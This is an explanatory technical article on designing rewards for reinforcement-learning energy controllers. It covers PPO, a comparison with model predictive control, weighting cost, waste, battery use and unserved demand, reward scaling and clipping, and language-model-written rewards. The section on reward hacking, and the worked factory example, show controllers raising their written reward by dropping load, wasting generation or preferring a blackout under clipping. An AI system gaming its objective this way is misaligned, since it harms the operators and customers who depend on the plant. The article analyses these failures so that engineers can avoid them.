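# Reward design for reinforcement learning in energy dispatch: cost, waste, demand and storage

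## How a learned controller dispatches energy

Energy dispatch means deciding, step by step, how much energy each source, store and flexible load supplies or takes. National grid operators do this with power stations. A factory with solar panels, a battery and a generator does it on a much smaller scale, deciding every few minutes whether to buy electricity now or later, charge or discharge the battery, and run the generator. Many sites leave these decisions to a controller that follows a few fixed rules. Researchers have also tried reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program issues commands, receives a number called a reward after each one, and changes its behaviour to increase the total reward over time.

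The reward is a number calculated from a formula that an engineer writes. Training pushes the controller to improve whatever the formula measures. If the formula measures only the electricity bill, the controller learns to lower the bill, regardless of other effects on the plant. How well the plant runs therefore depends on the formula at least as much as on the learning method.

### The plant and the controller already in it

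A factory might have machines that draw electricity (the load), solar panels on the roof, a battery and a grid connection. It may also have generators that burn gas or diesel, and a heat store, usually an insulated tank of hot water. *AutoGrid AI* (Guo, Eckhert and colleagues, 2025) studies similar plants that serve farms and small towns. These are called microgrids, which are local grids that can run alongside the main grid or disconnect from it.

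Power flowing into the wiring must equal power flowing out at every moment. On a national network, as Kelly, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2020) explain in *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation*, operators read the balance from the frequency, and a drift of about 2 hertz from the normal 50 or 60 would probably bring down the whole grid. A single site has it easier, because its grid connection makes up the difference. Hussain, Samar and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of MILP, MPC, and Reinforcement Learning for Commercial Battery Dispatch*, write the balance for a commercial building in Portugal as

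$$g^{\text{buy}}_t - g^{\text{sell}}_t = L_t - P^{\text{PV}}_t + c_t - d_t$$

Here $L_t$ is the load during step $t$, $P^{\text{PV}}_t$ the solar output, $c_t$ the power charging the battery and $d_t$ the power it discharges. The left side is what the site buys from the grid minus what it sells. Weather and production set the load and the solar output, so the controller can affect the bill only by choosing $c_t$ and $d_t$.

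The battery's state of charge, the energy it holds, carries over from one step to the next. Charging and discharging both lose some energy. Hussain and colleagues assume 95% efficiency in each direction, which gives a round-trip efficiency of about 90% (0.95 × 0.95). Their building paid €0.09 per kilowatt-hour at night and €0.20 at peak times, and received €0.055 for energy it exported. At those prices, storing energy at night for use at peak times pays well even after the losses, but buying energy to export it always loses money.

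A conventional controller handles all this by following an order of priority. In the version described in *Real-Time Energy Management Strategies for Community Microgrids* (Uddin, Mo and Dong, 2025), surplus solar and wind power first charges the battery, up to its power limit, and the rest goes to the grid. When there is a shortfall, the battery discharges, the grid covers what remains, and a diesel generator starts only if both fall short. During a grid outage, the site runs on its own sources. Guo and colleagues use a similar rule as a baseline and point out that it ignores prices and emissions, so it acts the same way at €0.09 as at €0.20. But an operator can read the rule in a minute and predict what it will do.

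Such rules form one of several layers of control. Below them, local control loops hold temperatures and run pumps and valves. Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues (2026) describe these layers for heating and ventilation plant in *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control*, and insist that the place of reinforcement learning among them "must be argued rather than assumed". In practice, reinforcement learning often replaces the dispatch rules in the supervisory layer and leaves the local loops unchanged.

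### Dispatch as a sequential decision problem

Reinforcement learning requires the task to be framed as a Markov decision process. At each step the controller receives an observation and issues a command, the plant moves to a new state, and the controller receives a reward. The policy is the learned rule that turns observations into commands.

*The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller for the heating network of a research factory at the Technical University of Darmstadt. The network has two combined heat and power units, which burn gas to make both heat and electricity, a gas boiler, and a heat store that the controller can charge or discharge. A second tank between the heat sources and the consumers acts as a passive buffer.

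The observation there consists of three temperatures from each tank, the heat demand, the electricity demand of the rest of the factory, current energy prices, the factory's operating mode, which machines are on, and how long the heat and power units have been running. This is less than the full state of the plant, because hot water settles in layers and three temperature readings per tank are not enough to determine exactly how much heat it holds. The observation also does not include any forecast of demand or prices.

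Every three minutes, the policy picks a command that puts each of four components in one of three settings. The units that make heat can be off, or on at one of two temperatures, and the store can discharge, idle or charge. This gives 81 possible commands. The software blocks any command that would switch off a heat and power unit before it has run for three hours.

The next state depends on the command and on many factors the controller does not influence, such as production schedules, the market price and the local control loops. The reward is a weighted sum that subtracts the cost of electricity, gas and maintenance, along with penalties for water below its target temperature, each machine start, machine runs shorter than the minimum, and training runs that had to end early.

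Training does not maximise the reward of any single step. It maximises the discounted sum of future rewards,

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number just below 1, shrinks each reward according to how far off it lies. Small differences in $\gamma$ matter a great deal. Hussain and colleagues work in quarter-hour steps, 96 to the day, and calculate that a reward one day ahead keeps about 91% of its weight at $\gamma = 0.999$ but only 38% at 0.99. The length of the step matters as well. With a command every three minutes, a day has 480 steps, and the same two discount factors leave 62% and less than 1%. An engineer who shortens the control interval and leaves $\gamma$ alone has made the controller more short-sighted, perhaps without noticing. The Darmstadt team searched for a good value of $\gamma$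 automatically and compared the candidates on their undiscounted totals, which keeps a convenient discount from flattering the result.

### Proximal policy optimisation

The Darmstadt controller and those of Guo and Uddin all learn through proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). When a controller learns by trial and error, a single large update based on a small batch of experience can ruin its policy. PPO addresses this by improving the policy in small, limited steps.

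The policy is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible command. During training, the software picks commands at random according to those probabilities, so it also tries less likely ones. Each round of training goes as follows.

First, the current policy runs the plant, which is almost always simulated, and the software records every observation, command and reward. For one of their microgrids, Guo and colleagues collected a full week of data, or 2,016 five-minute steps, before each update.

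Next, the software estimates whether each command turned out better or worse than expected. A second network, the value function $V$, predicts the discounted reward still to come from a given state $s_t$. The surprise in one step is

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Suppose $V$ stands at −40 early one evening, meaning an expected bill of €40 for the rest of the night. The battery discharges, the site spends €1 in that step, and $V$ for the following state is −37. Ignoring the discount, the surprise is −1 − 37 + 40 = +2: the command did €2 better than expected. Since some consequences take longer to appear, PPO adds in the surprises of later steps with shrinking weights,

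$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

up to the end of the recorded run. The setting $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, fixes how quickly the weights shrink. The total, $\hat{A}_t$, is the estimated advantage of the command.

Then the policy changes. Commands with a positive advantage become more probable and those with a negative advantage less so. Without a limit, the optimiser would push these probabilities as far as the batch seemed to justify. PPO therefore maximises a clipped objective:

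$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \min\left(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \rho^{\text{clip}}_t \hat{A}_t\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of recorded steps. The ratio $\rho_t$ is the new policy's probability of giving the recorded command divided by the old policy's, so it equals 1 before any change. (Schulman and colleagues use the letter $r$ for it, which is easy to confuse with the reward.) The clipped ratio $\rho^{\text{clip}}_t$ is the same number, except that it can't go below $1-\epsilon$ or above $1+\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is a setting, often 0.2. The min takes the smaller of the two products.

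The command discussed earlier had an advantage of +2. If the old policy chose it 10% of the time and the new policy chooses it 15% of the time, the ratio is 1.5 and the unclipped product is 3. The clipped product is 1.2 × 2 = 2.4, and the objective uses the smaller of the two. Raising the probability above 12% therefore doesn't increase the objective any further for this command. For a command with an advantage of −2 and the same old probability, the objective stops increasing once the new probability has fallen to 8%. If an update instead raised that command's probability to 15%, the products would be −3 and −2.4, and the objective would use −3. Taking the minimum keeps the full penalty, so the next adjustment can undo the mistake.

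The optimiser makes several passes over the same batch of data. The new policy then replaces the old one, the software discards the batch, and the next round begins.

Clipping improved results when Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the objective on seven simulated robot tasks, using a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the best result on each task. The average score was 0.82 with $\epsilon = 0.2$ and −0.39 without any limit, though one task accounts for the negative sign. However, *Proximal Policy Optimization*, OpenAI's guide for programmers, warns that the new policy can still end up too far from the old one, because clipping removes the gain from a large change but doesn't prevent the change. OpenAI's code also stops an update early when the two policies have drifted too far apart.

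PPO optimises whatever reward it is given, whether or not that reward is right. The reward enters the calculation only as $r_t$ in the surprise. If one sign were reversed, so that buying power added to the reward, PPO would train a controller to buy as much as it could, and training would progress just as steadily. The limit on each update would not prevent this, because it is measured from the policy the last update produced, so small changes can add up to a change of any size over thousands of rounds. A smooth training curve is therefore evidence that the optimisation works, but not that the plant is being run well.

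### Why not simply plan ahead?

Model predictive control (MPC) is another alternative to a learned controller. An MPC controller uses a model of the plant and a forecast to work out the best schedule for the coming hours, applies the first step, and then solves the problem again with fresh measurements. Unlike the fixed rules, it takes prices into account, and it needs no training by trial and error.

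The case for reinforcement learning over MPC is largely that it can save modelling work and computing time. MPC relies on a model that someone has to build and maintain. It also solves an optimisation problem at every step, which can take too long on a large system, and Kelly and colleagues give this delay as a reason to try learning on national networks. A trained policy only has to evaluate a neural network. In principle, learning can also handle equipment that is hard to describe in equations.

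Part of that advantage disappears because PPO needs far more training than any factory will allow on its real boilers, so somebody has to build a simulator. The Darmstadt team built one and calibrated it against measurements. When a tariff changes or a new machine arrives, an engineer can edit the MPC problem, while a learned policy may need retraining. MPC can also state limits, such as capacity, as constraints separate from the cost, so its plan has to respect them. A reward often includes such a limit only as a penalty, and the policy may exceed the limit if the savings outweigh the penalty. Like PPO, MPC minimises a cost that someone wrote down, so a wrong price will lead to poor decisions with either method.

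Most results so far favour MPC. For the Portuguese building, perfect knowledge of the year would have saved €7,734, or 24.6% of the bill. A simple planner that ran once a day and assumed each day would repeat the one before achieved 99.2% of that saving. A reinforcement learning agent, trained with a method other than PPO, left the building €1,284 worse off over the year than it would have been without a battery. The planner had a slight advantage because it could use the previous day's load and solar output, while the agent received only current values. Hussain and colleagues list the missing forecasts first among their explanations. *How to Effectively Manage the Energy in Residential Systems* (2026) also finds clearly higher electricity costs for rules and for reinforcement learning than for MPC or a hybrid of MPC and learning, but MPC had the advantage of perfect forecasts in that study.

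The gap between reinforcement learning and MPC is smaller outside simulation. *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis et al., 2025) reports a month-long test of each method in an occupied house in Indiana. MPC saved 18.1% of heating energy and reinforcement learning 20.9%, but the margins of error were so wide that the difference means little. Setting up the learned controller in another house would take an estimated six days, compared with nine for MPC. The learned controller also kept the house cooler, and the occupants complained three times. It builds its own model of the house from past data, so the saving in setup time may not carry over to PPO, which would need the simulator.

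PPO does well against simple rules in simulation, where Uddin and colleagues report operating costs 18% lower. There is little evidence from real equipment, and it is less favorable. In simulation, the Darmstadt policy's energy cost was 7.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with 8.8 cents under the existing rules. Over three days on the actual plant, however, it was 8.6 cents, compared with 8.3 cents under the rules.

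### The reward and what the operator wants

The true objective is what the operator wants from the plant, even if no one has written it as a formula. At Darmstadt it covers cost, reliable heat, efficient use of fuel, little wear on the machines and low emissions. The written reward is the formula that training maximises, and it almost always differs from the true objective. Some of the operator's aims have no market price, so an engineer has to choose a weight for them, and the reward omits others. The Darmstadt reward, as Lademann and colleagues describe it, has no separate term for efficiency or emissions. Sometimes the difference is deliberate. Kelly and colleagues note that training on a hand-crafted reward can give better results in practice than training on the score used for final evaluation.

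Reward hacking is raising the written reward in a way that lowers the true objective. Guo and colleagues trained a PPO controller for a microgrid in New Mexico, penalising it for staying connected to the grid and for failing to meet the load. The trained controller kept the generator and fuel cell at high output all day, and Guo and colleagues suggested adding a penalty for wasted power.

A controller can also fail without reward hacking. The reward for the agent in the Portuguese building was the negative of the electricity cost, and the agent ran up a higher cost than an idle battery would have. This was a failure of training, because the agent did badly on both the written reward and the true objective. Such a failure is immediately visible in the reward total, while reward hacking is harder to catch because the total looks good.

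## Combining cost, waste and utilisation in one number

PPO needs a single number after every step, but an operator usually cares about several quantities at once. The usual answer is to measure each quantity, multiply it by a weight and add up the results. For a plant with solar panels and a battery, the reward for step $t$ might be

$$r_t = -C_t - w_W W_t + w_U U_t - w_D D_t$$

Here $C_t$ is the cost of energy during the step, in euros. The other three quantities are in kilowatt-hours (kWh). $W_t$ is waste, in this case curtailment, which is solar energy the panels could have produced but the plant did not use, store or sell. $U_t$ is utilisation, here the energy the battery delivers. $D_t$ is unserved demand, the energy the plant needed but did not receive.

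The formula combines a cost in euros with quantities in kWh, so each weight must be a price in euros per kWh. If $w_W$ is 0.05, the controller gains by spending up to 5 cents to save one kWh of solar energy from curtailment. If $w_U$ is 0.02, it gains by spending up to 2 cents to get one more kWh out of the battery. If $w_D$ is 1.00, it gains by leaving a machine without power whenever supplying that machine costs more than €1 per kWh. Leaving a term out of the formula sets its price to zero.

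The length of the time step matters here too. Plant data often come in kilowatts, and 60 kW over a quarter of an hour is 15 kWh. An engineer who enters 60 instead of 15 gives that term four times the intended weight.

Published rewards differ in whether they reward or penalise utilisation. *Deep Learning Innovations for Energy Efficiency* (2025) describes a car-charging controller that earns a bonus for charging while the solar panels are producing. *Gym4ReaL* (Salaorni, De Paola and colleagues, 2025) instead penalises battery use in its microgrid simulator, where the reward is the profit from trading with the grid, minus the cost of battery wear, minus a weighted penalty for commands that the battery cannot carry out. *A Reinforcement Learning Approach for Optimal Control in Microgrids* (2025) uses the same three terms. Penalising battery use is easier to defend than rewarding it, because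 the cost term already includes any money the battery saves but does not include wear.

### A factory small enough to work out by hand

The following factory is invented. It runs for four one-hour steps, so a steady 1 kW in any step comes to 1 kWh.

| Hour | Load (kW) | Solar (kW) | Import price (€/kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 80 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 40 | 60 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 60 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 60 | 0 | 0.30 |

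The site cannot export electricity. Its battery starts empty, holds 100 kWh, and charges or discharges at up to 50 kW. It is 90% efficient in each direction, so 81% of the energy that goes in comes back out. The controller can also disconnect machines, leaving their demand unserved.

If the battery stays idle, the factory curtails 40 kWh of solar energy in the first hour and 20 in the second. It then buys 120 kWh in the evening for €36.00.

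If the factory stores the surplus, those 60 kWh go into the battery and 48.6 kWh come back out. The factory buys the other 71.4 kWh at the evening price, for €21.42. The priority rule at many existing sites would store the surplus in this way.

A better policy also fills the battery with cheap power. It charges at the full 50 kW in both of the first two hours, which takes 40 kWh from the grid at a cost of €4.00. The battery returns 81 kWh in the evening and leaves 39 kWh to buy for €11.70, so the total bill is €15.70.

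The last policy stores the surplus, uses it in the evening, and disconnects whatever the battery cannot supply. It buys nothing.

| Policy | Bill (€) | Curtailed (kWh) | Battery output (kWh) | Unserved (kWh) | Reward, cost and waste only | Reward, all four terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle battery | 36.00 | 60 | 0 | 0 | −39.00 | −39.00 |
| Store surplus | 21.42 | 0 | 48.6 | 0 | −21.42 | −20.45 |
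| Store surplus, buy cheap power | 15.70 | 0 | 81 | 0 | −15.70 | −14.08 |
| Store surplus, drop remaining load | 0.00 | 0 | 48.6 | 71.4 | 0.00 | −70.43 |

The two reward columns use the weights given above: €0.05 per curtailed kWh, €0.02 per kWh of battery output and €1.00 per unserved kWh. When the reward counts only cost and waste, the policy that stops production for most of the evening ranks first. Its score of zero is the highest possible under that formula, and changing $w_W$ makes no difference. A PPO run that found this policy would have correctly maximised the reward it was given.

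To stop dropped load from paying off, $w_D$ must exceed €0.30 per kWh, the price of the power it avoids buying. Comparing the last two rows of the table gives a threshold of only about €0.22 (15.70 divided by 71.4), because the table leaves out a fifth policy, which fills the battery with cheap power and then drops the remaining 39 kWh. At a weight of €0.25, that policy costs €4.00 in power and €9.75 in penalties. The total of €13.75 is less than the €15.70 cost of meeting all demand. An engineer who tests a weight only against the policies that come to mind can easily set it too low.

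Some rewards are based on energy rather than money. The reward in *Gym-ANM* (Henry and Ernst, 2021), a simulator of local distribution networks, subtracts the energy lost in the lines, in storage and through curtailment. It also subtracts a weighted penalty for overloaded lines and for voltages outside their limits. *Optimizing Energy Management of Smart Grid using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts the same energy losses. Gym-ANM counts energy going into the battery as lost, then subtracts whatever comes back out from that loss. When the example factory stores 60 kWh, it gets 48.6 kWh back, so the loss is 11.4 kWh.

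For the factory, these energy losses are 60 kWh if the battery sits idle, 11.4 kWh if it stores the surplus, 19 kWh if the factory also buys cheap power, and 11.4 kWh if the factory drops the load. The cheapest way to serve the whole load now ranks below plain storage, because filling the battery from the grid loses more energy. Serving the evening load scores the same as dropping it. The formula suits the network operator in *Gym-ANM*, who pays for losses and whose connection to the wider grid always covers any shortfall, but not a factory whose electricity price varies by the hour.

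### The reward of a hydrogen microgrid

Atef, Alahakoon and colleagues (2026) give a complete PPO reward with its units in *Feasibility-Aware Energy Management of a Hydrogen-Enabled Community Microgrid*. They simulate 1,000 households in Rockhampton, Australia, with solar panels, a little wind power, a 5,300 kWh battery and a diesel generator for grid outages. An electrolyser can turn surplus electricity into hydrogen, and a fuel cell can turn the hydrogen back into electricity. Every hour the policy gives one command each to the battery, generator and hydrogen plant, and software replaces any impossible command with the nearest possible one.

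| What the reward counts | Effect on the reward (Australian dollars) |
|---|---|
| Electricity bought | minus the hourly price, on average 0.306 per kWh |
| Electricity sold | plus 0.060 per kWh |
| Energy into or out of the battery | minus 0.01 per kWh |
| Diesel electricity | minus 0.20 per kWh |
| Hydrogen produced | minus 0.40 per kg |
| Hydrogen used | minus 2.00 per kg |
| Unserved demand | minus 5 per kWh |
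| Battery away from half full | minus 0.02 per hour, times the deviation as a share of capacity |
| Hydrogen tank away from half full | minus 0.01 per hour, times the deviation as a share of capacity |

An unserved kWh costs about sixteen times as much as an average kWh from the grid, so the controller gains nothing by dropping load that the grid could supply. Curtailment has no term of its own, but curtailed energy earns no export revenue. The last two terms are meant to discourage the controller from running the stores completely full or empty, but they are too small to have much effect. A battery that sat empty all year would be penalised only A$88. The weight of 0.02 can't be compared directly with the 0.01 for battery use because their units differ.

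Atef and colleagues gave the grid a 1% chance of failing in any hour. Over a year, the microgrid earned A$195,691 more from energy than it spent on running costs, and it served 99.77% of demand. Both figures depend heavily on the simulated conditions. The solar panels produced more than three times what the households used, and the simulation set no limit on exports, which came to 2.8 times local demand. Since the grid could supply any amount of power in the other 99% of hours, a controller that never used the storage would also have served about 99% of demand.

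Judging by the battery figures, the policy fell well short of the best available score. Storing surplus solar energy to replace a later grid purchase at the average price, rather than exporting it, gains about A$0.22 per kWh delivered, after losses and the charge for battery use. Yet the battery delivered only 20 MWh that year, less than four times its capacity, while the community bought 1,387 MWh from the grid.

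When the chance of an outage rose to 5% per hour, the operating balance fell by only 13%, to A$169,892, but unserved demand rose more than fivefold, from 9.3 to 49.6 MWh. At A$5 per kWh, that shortfall comes to about A$248,000, so the year's total under the printed reward formula falls from roughly +149,000 to −78,000. The operating balance alone would make the microgrid seem to have coped well.

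The +149,000 is also hard to reconcile with the rewards the study reports from training, which are negative. The best yearly total was −8,938, in the 95th of 300 simulated years. Two years later the total fell to −1.25 million, and in the final year it was −22,079. Scaling by a positive constant cannot explain the difference, because it would not change the sign. Either training used a different formula from the printed one, or the policy behind the annual results behaved very differently from those in the training record. Atef and colleagues say they do not know which saved version of the policy produced the annual results.

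They also acknowledge the study's other limits. They trained the policy once, with a single random seed (the number that fixes all the random choices in a run), and tested it on the same year of data used for training. They never varied the coefficients or ran another controller for comparison. The study therefore gives a complete example of such a reward, but no evidence that its coefficients are good.

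### Scaling and clipping

Programmers often rescale rewards before training. Reward totals are harder for PPO's value network to predict when they range from thousands to millions. Atef and colleagues list problems with that network among the possible causes of the collapse they report.

Multiplying the whole reward by one positive constant is safe because it doesn't change how policies rank. *Bridging Artificial Intelligence and Power Systems Education Using a Hands-On Executable Framework* (2026) does this in a teaching example, where the reward for running a 60 kWh battery is the negative of the full cost, scaled down.

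Scaling each term separately changes the exchange rates. Manjavacas, Campoy-Nieves and colleagues (2024) give a common reward for heating and cooling in *An experimental evaluation of Deep Reinforcement Learning algorithms for HVAC control*:

$$r_t = -(1-\omega)\,\lambda_P P_t - \omega\,\lambda_C C_t$$

In this formula, $P_t$ is the power drawn and $C_t$ is the distance in degrees between the room temperature and the comfort range. The weight $\omega$ sets their relative importance, and the factors $\lambda_P$ and $\lambda_C$ bring watts and degrees to a similar size. One degree of discomfort therefore counts as much as $\omega\lambda_C / ((1-\omega)\lambda_P)$ watts. Even when $\omega$ is 0.5, the balance depends on the scaling factors. If $\lambda_P$ is 0.0001 and $\lambda_C$ is 1, one degree counts as much as 10,000 watts, and changing $\lambda_P$ to 0.001 cuts that to 1,000.

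Engineers also often scale every term to between 0 and 1 before weighting it. In the example factory, an engineer might divide each quantity by the largest value in the table: €36 for the bill, 60 kWh for curtailment and 71.4 kWh for unserved demand. With equal weights, a curtailed kWh then carries the same penalty as 36/60 = €0.60 on the bill, and an unserved kWh the same as 36/71.4 = €0.50. This penalises wasting solar energy more than stopping a machine, which few operators would accept if they saw the penalties in euros.

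Clipping replaces any reward beyond a fixed limit with the limit. This keeps extreme values out of training, but it also gives a bad outcome and a much worse one the same reward if both are beyond the limit. Suppose the factory's reward counts only cost and unserved demand, at €1 per unserved kWh, and the software clips each hour's reward at −20. Buying the full 60 kWh in an evening hour scores −18. Falling 3 kWh short would score −20.10 and a blackout of the whole factory would score −60, but the software clips both to −20.

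Clipping the reward also affects how the controller spreads a shortage. If the factory stores its surplus and buys nothing in the evening, it will be 71.4 kWh short however it uses the battery. Splitting the battery's 48.6 kWh evenly leaves each hour 35.7 kWh short, and the two hours score −20 each, for a total of −40. Using the whole battery in the third hour leaves 11.4 kWh unserved there and blacks out the fourth hour completely, for a total of −31.40. Both choices would score −71.40 without clipping, but with it the controller scores better by causing the blackout. Dividing every reward by 75, the worst loss that any single hour can produce here, would keep the numbers just as small without any of these effects.

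Henry and Ernst multiply violations of the network's limits by 1,000 and clip the reward at −100. A violation of 0.1 on the simulator's scale is enough to reach that floor, and larger violations score no worse, so the clipping hides the difference between a slightly overloaded line and a badly overloaded one. A collapse of the grid ends the simulation and incurs a separate penalty of $100/(1-\gamma)$, which is 20,000 at their discount factor of 0.995. Receiving −100 in every step forever would give the same discounted total, so a controller can never improve its score by collapsing the grid to escape further penalties.

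### Choosing the weights

Some of the weights can be set from known prices. The tariff gives the price of imported power, and a fuel invoice gives the cost of running the generator. An operator can often calculate others. For example, if a 60 kW production line earns €300 an hour, each unserved kWh costs €5. Comfort, wear and emissions are harder to price, and most researchers have set their weights by trial and error.

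Researchers agree little on how to structure these rewards. A 2025 review by Togashi in *Energy and Buildings* found 68 different reward structures across 79 studies, with weights that their designers had chosen by trial, as Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026) report in *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*. Citing the same review, Zaregarizi and Yavari (2026) report in *PIRS* that most of these formulas fit one problem and rarely transfer to other types of building or other climates. A weight copied from a published study is therefore a guess, and a bad guess can reward the wrong behaviour. When Liebeskind and colleagues tried twelve weights on one simulated house, leaving the heating off scored best at the lowest weights.

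*Optimal Planning of Hybrid Energy Storage Systems using Curtailed Renewable Energy* (2022) set a penalty factor by trial and error. The controller charged a battery with energy that would otherwise be wasted, and was penalised for commands that exceeded what the battery could take or give. A small penalty factor led to commands large enough to damage a real battery, while a large one made the controller too conservative and reduced profit. The researchers chose an intermediate factor of 100. Guo and colleagues also set the reward for their second microgrid, in the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic, by testing and tuning. That reward combines trading income and a bonus for renewable energy with penalties for unmet load and for staying connected to the grid.

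A search over reward weights needs measures that don't depend on the weights, such as the bill in euros and the curtailed and unserved energy in kWh. Total reward is not comparable between settings, because doubling a penalty lowers it even if the plant behaves exactly as before.

Before any training, an engineer can test a candidate formula by scoring the existing controller's past behaviour against a few policies that nobody would want. In the example factory, the existing priority rule stores the surplus at a cost of €21.42, while dropping the remaining load costs $71.4 \times w_D$. Dividing €21.42 by 71.4 shows that the existing rule scores better only if $w_D$ is above €0.30, which is the correct threshold.

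After training, the same reference shows whether a learned policy is good in absolute terms. *Towards Affordable Energy* (Aguilar Escamilla, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) simulates a utility that pays customers to shift their demand, and lets users set the balance between the utility's revenue, customers' costs and grid reliability. Its PPO policy beat every hand-designed rule on the combined reward. Customers' bills were also lower, which is more convincing because PPO had trained on the combined reward. Salaorni and colleagues also found that PPO earned more than simple rules in their microgrid, though its profit varied widely from one test to the next.

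Zaregarizi and Yavari show how a comparison without such a reference can mislead. They trained controllers for five simulated houses, using a method other than PPO, and reported each result relative to a rule-based controller. A reward with 60% of its weight on energy use, 20% on comfort and 20% on electricity use at expensive times led to costs 11% above those of the rule-based controller. A reward that counted only energy use led to costs 35% above those of the rule-based controller. Both policies were worse than the rules, but comparing them only with each other would make the mixed reward look like a success.

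The reward for energy use alone also led to 20% more electricity use than the rules, while the mixed reward led to 3% more. The choice of weights cannot explain why a policy trained only to reduce energy use did worse on that measure. Training lasted under six simulated years, so the policies had probably not learned enough to show what either set of weights would eventually produce. The simulator also did not provide indoor temperatures, so Zaregarizi and Yavari used outdoor temperatures in the comfort term. No controller can change these, so the term varied only with the weather and gave the controller no useful feedback.

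The weights can also vary with the outdoor temperature, as in *An environment-adaptive SAC-based HVAC control of single-zone residential and office buildings* (Wang, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2025). Another approach keeps the objectives separate and compares policies on all of them, which the simulator of Salaorni and colleagues supports for trading profit and battery wear. In the example factory, this rules out two policies without any weights. Buying cheap power costs less than storing the surplus alone or leaving the battery idle, and it is no worse on curtailment or unserved demand. If the operator also counts battery wear, those two policies can no longer be ruled out. Otherwise, the remaining options are a bill of €15.70 with full production and a bill of zero with 71.4 kWh unserved. To choose between them, someone still has to decide what an unserved kWh is worth.

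In *Non-conflicting Energy Minimization in Reinforcement Learning based Robot Control*, Peri, Perincherry and colleagues (2025) train walking robots without an exchange rate between task performance and energy use. They calculate one update that improves task performance and another that saves energy, then remove any part of the second that would work against the first. This gives the task strict priority over saving energy. The method would suit a factory that wants to save energy only where production does not suffer, but it fits less well where the operator would accept a small loss on one side for a large gain on the other.

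Since 2023, researchers have also had language models write the reward. The best-known system is Eureka, from the chip maker NVIDIA. As *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) explains, Eureka gives the model the simulator's code and prompts it to write a reward function in Python. It then trains policies on the candidates, gives the model the results and prompts it for improvements. According to *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026), Eureka's rewards reached the level of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks, but this required many full training runs.

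Those tasks, such as spinning a pen in a robot hand, have a clear definition of success. Eureka can't supply one by itself, which *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* calls a serious limitation. For an energy plant, that definition is largely the set of exchange rates. A better language model would not solve this, because the simulator's code does not contain the cost of a stopped production line. The instructions to the model can also hide the rates. *RDA* (2026), which uses a version of Eureka for comparison, includes a prompt that tells the model to scale every term to between 0 and 1 before weighting it. In the example factory, that step made the reward penalise a curtailed kWh more than an unserved one.

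There is little evidence on model-written rewards from energy control. Zaregarizi and Yavari warn that such rewards carry no guarantee of meeting comfort standards, but none of the controllers they tested used one. *Large Language Model-enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Low-Altitude Economy Networking* (2025) did test them, on a drone that relays data and should use as little energy as possible. The hand-written reward counted energy and a penalty. The language model added a term for the drone's position, because a well-placed drone needs less energy. A model can help in this way by suggesting a quantity that the engineers left out, but the weights on the two terms still had to be set.

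*Tutorial on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Wireless Networks* (2025) sets out how to check such code before training. Each candidate has to return a single number, follow a standard format and match the goals of the task. Of the candidates that pass, the procedure picks the one whose reward can change least between similar situations. That last step could choose the wrong reward in the example factory. A reward of cost and waste alone changes by at most 30 cents per kWh, while one that also charges €1 for unserved demand changes by up to €1. If both passed the earlier checks, the procedure would choose the first, which shuts down the evening shift.

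## How cost, waste and utilisation terms can be earned without doing the job

A high enough penalty for unserved demand stops a controller from saving money by shutting down production. It does not stop policies that keep every machine supplied, and these can still lower the measured cost or waste, or raise the measured battery use, without making the plant run any better. For the example factory, simple arithmetic gives the weight at which each of these shortcuts starts to increase the total reward.

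### What a price per kilowatt-hour leaves out

The cost term usually multiplies the energy bought in each step by the current price. Ali, Shaw and Mason (2026), in *Forecast Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Electricity Load Scheduling*, use such a term to train a PPO controller for a dairy farm's battery. Their reward contains only this term and a fixed penalty for charging above 85% or discharging below 15%, so it omits any expense that does not grow with the amount of energy bought. One such expense is the demand charge, a monthly fee that many industrial customers pay, set by the highest power they drew in the billing period.

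Suppose the example factory draws a steady 60 kW and pays €0.10 per kWh during an eight-hour night and €0.30 during two evening hours. Filling the empty battery takes 111.1 kWh from the grid (100 divided by 0.9) and costs €11.11. In the evening the battery delivers 90 kWh, which the factory would otherwise have bought for €27.00. One full cycle a day saves €15.89, or about €477 in 30 days.

But if the battery charges at 50 kW, the factory's draw rises from 60 to 110 kW. At a demand charge of €10 per kW, the extra 50 kW adds €500 to the monthly bill, so the factory loses €23 by using the battery. A reward based only on the price per kWh would count the same month as a gain of €477.

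The break-even demand charge is €9.53 per kW (€477 divided by 50). If the factory spreads the same charge over the whole night, it draws only 13.9 kW, which adds €139 in demand charges and leaves €338 of the saving. The energy costs the same at either speed, so a reward that leaves out peak demand gives PPO no incentive to charge slowly.

An engineer can add the demand charge to the reward, but the timing needs care. With hourly steps and a discount factor of 0.99, a fee that falls due 30 days later keeps less than a thousandth of its weight. It works better to charge each increase in the peak when it happens:

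$$C_t = p_t E_t + D\,\max(0,\; g_t - M_t)$$

Here $E_t$ is the energy bought in step $t$, $p_t$ its price, $g_t$ the power drawn from the grid, $M_t$ the highest power drawn so far that month and $D$ the demand charge per kW. If $M_t$ starts each month at zero, the charges for its increases add up to the full fee.

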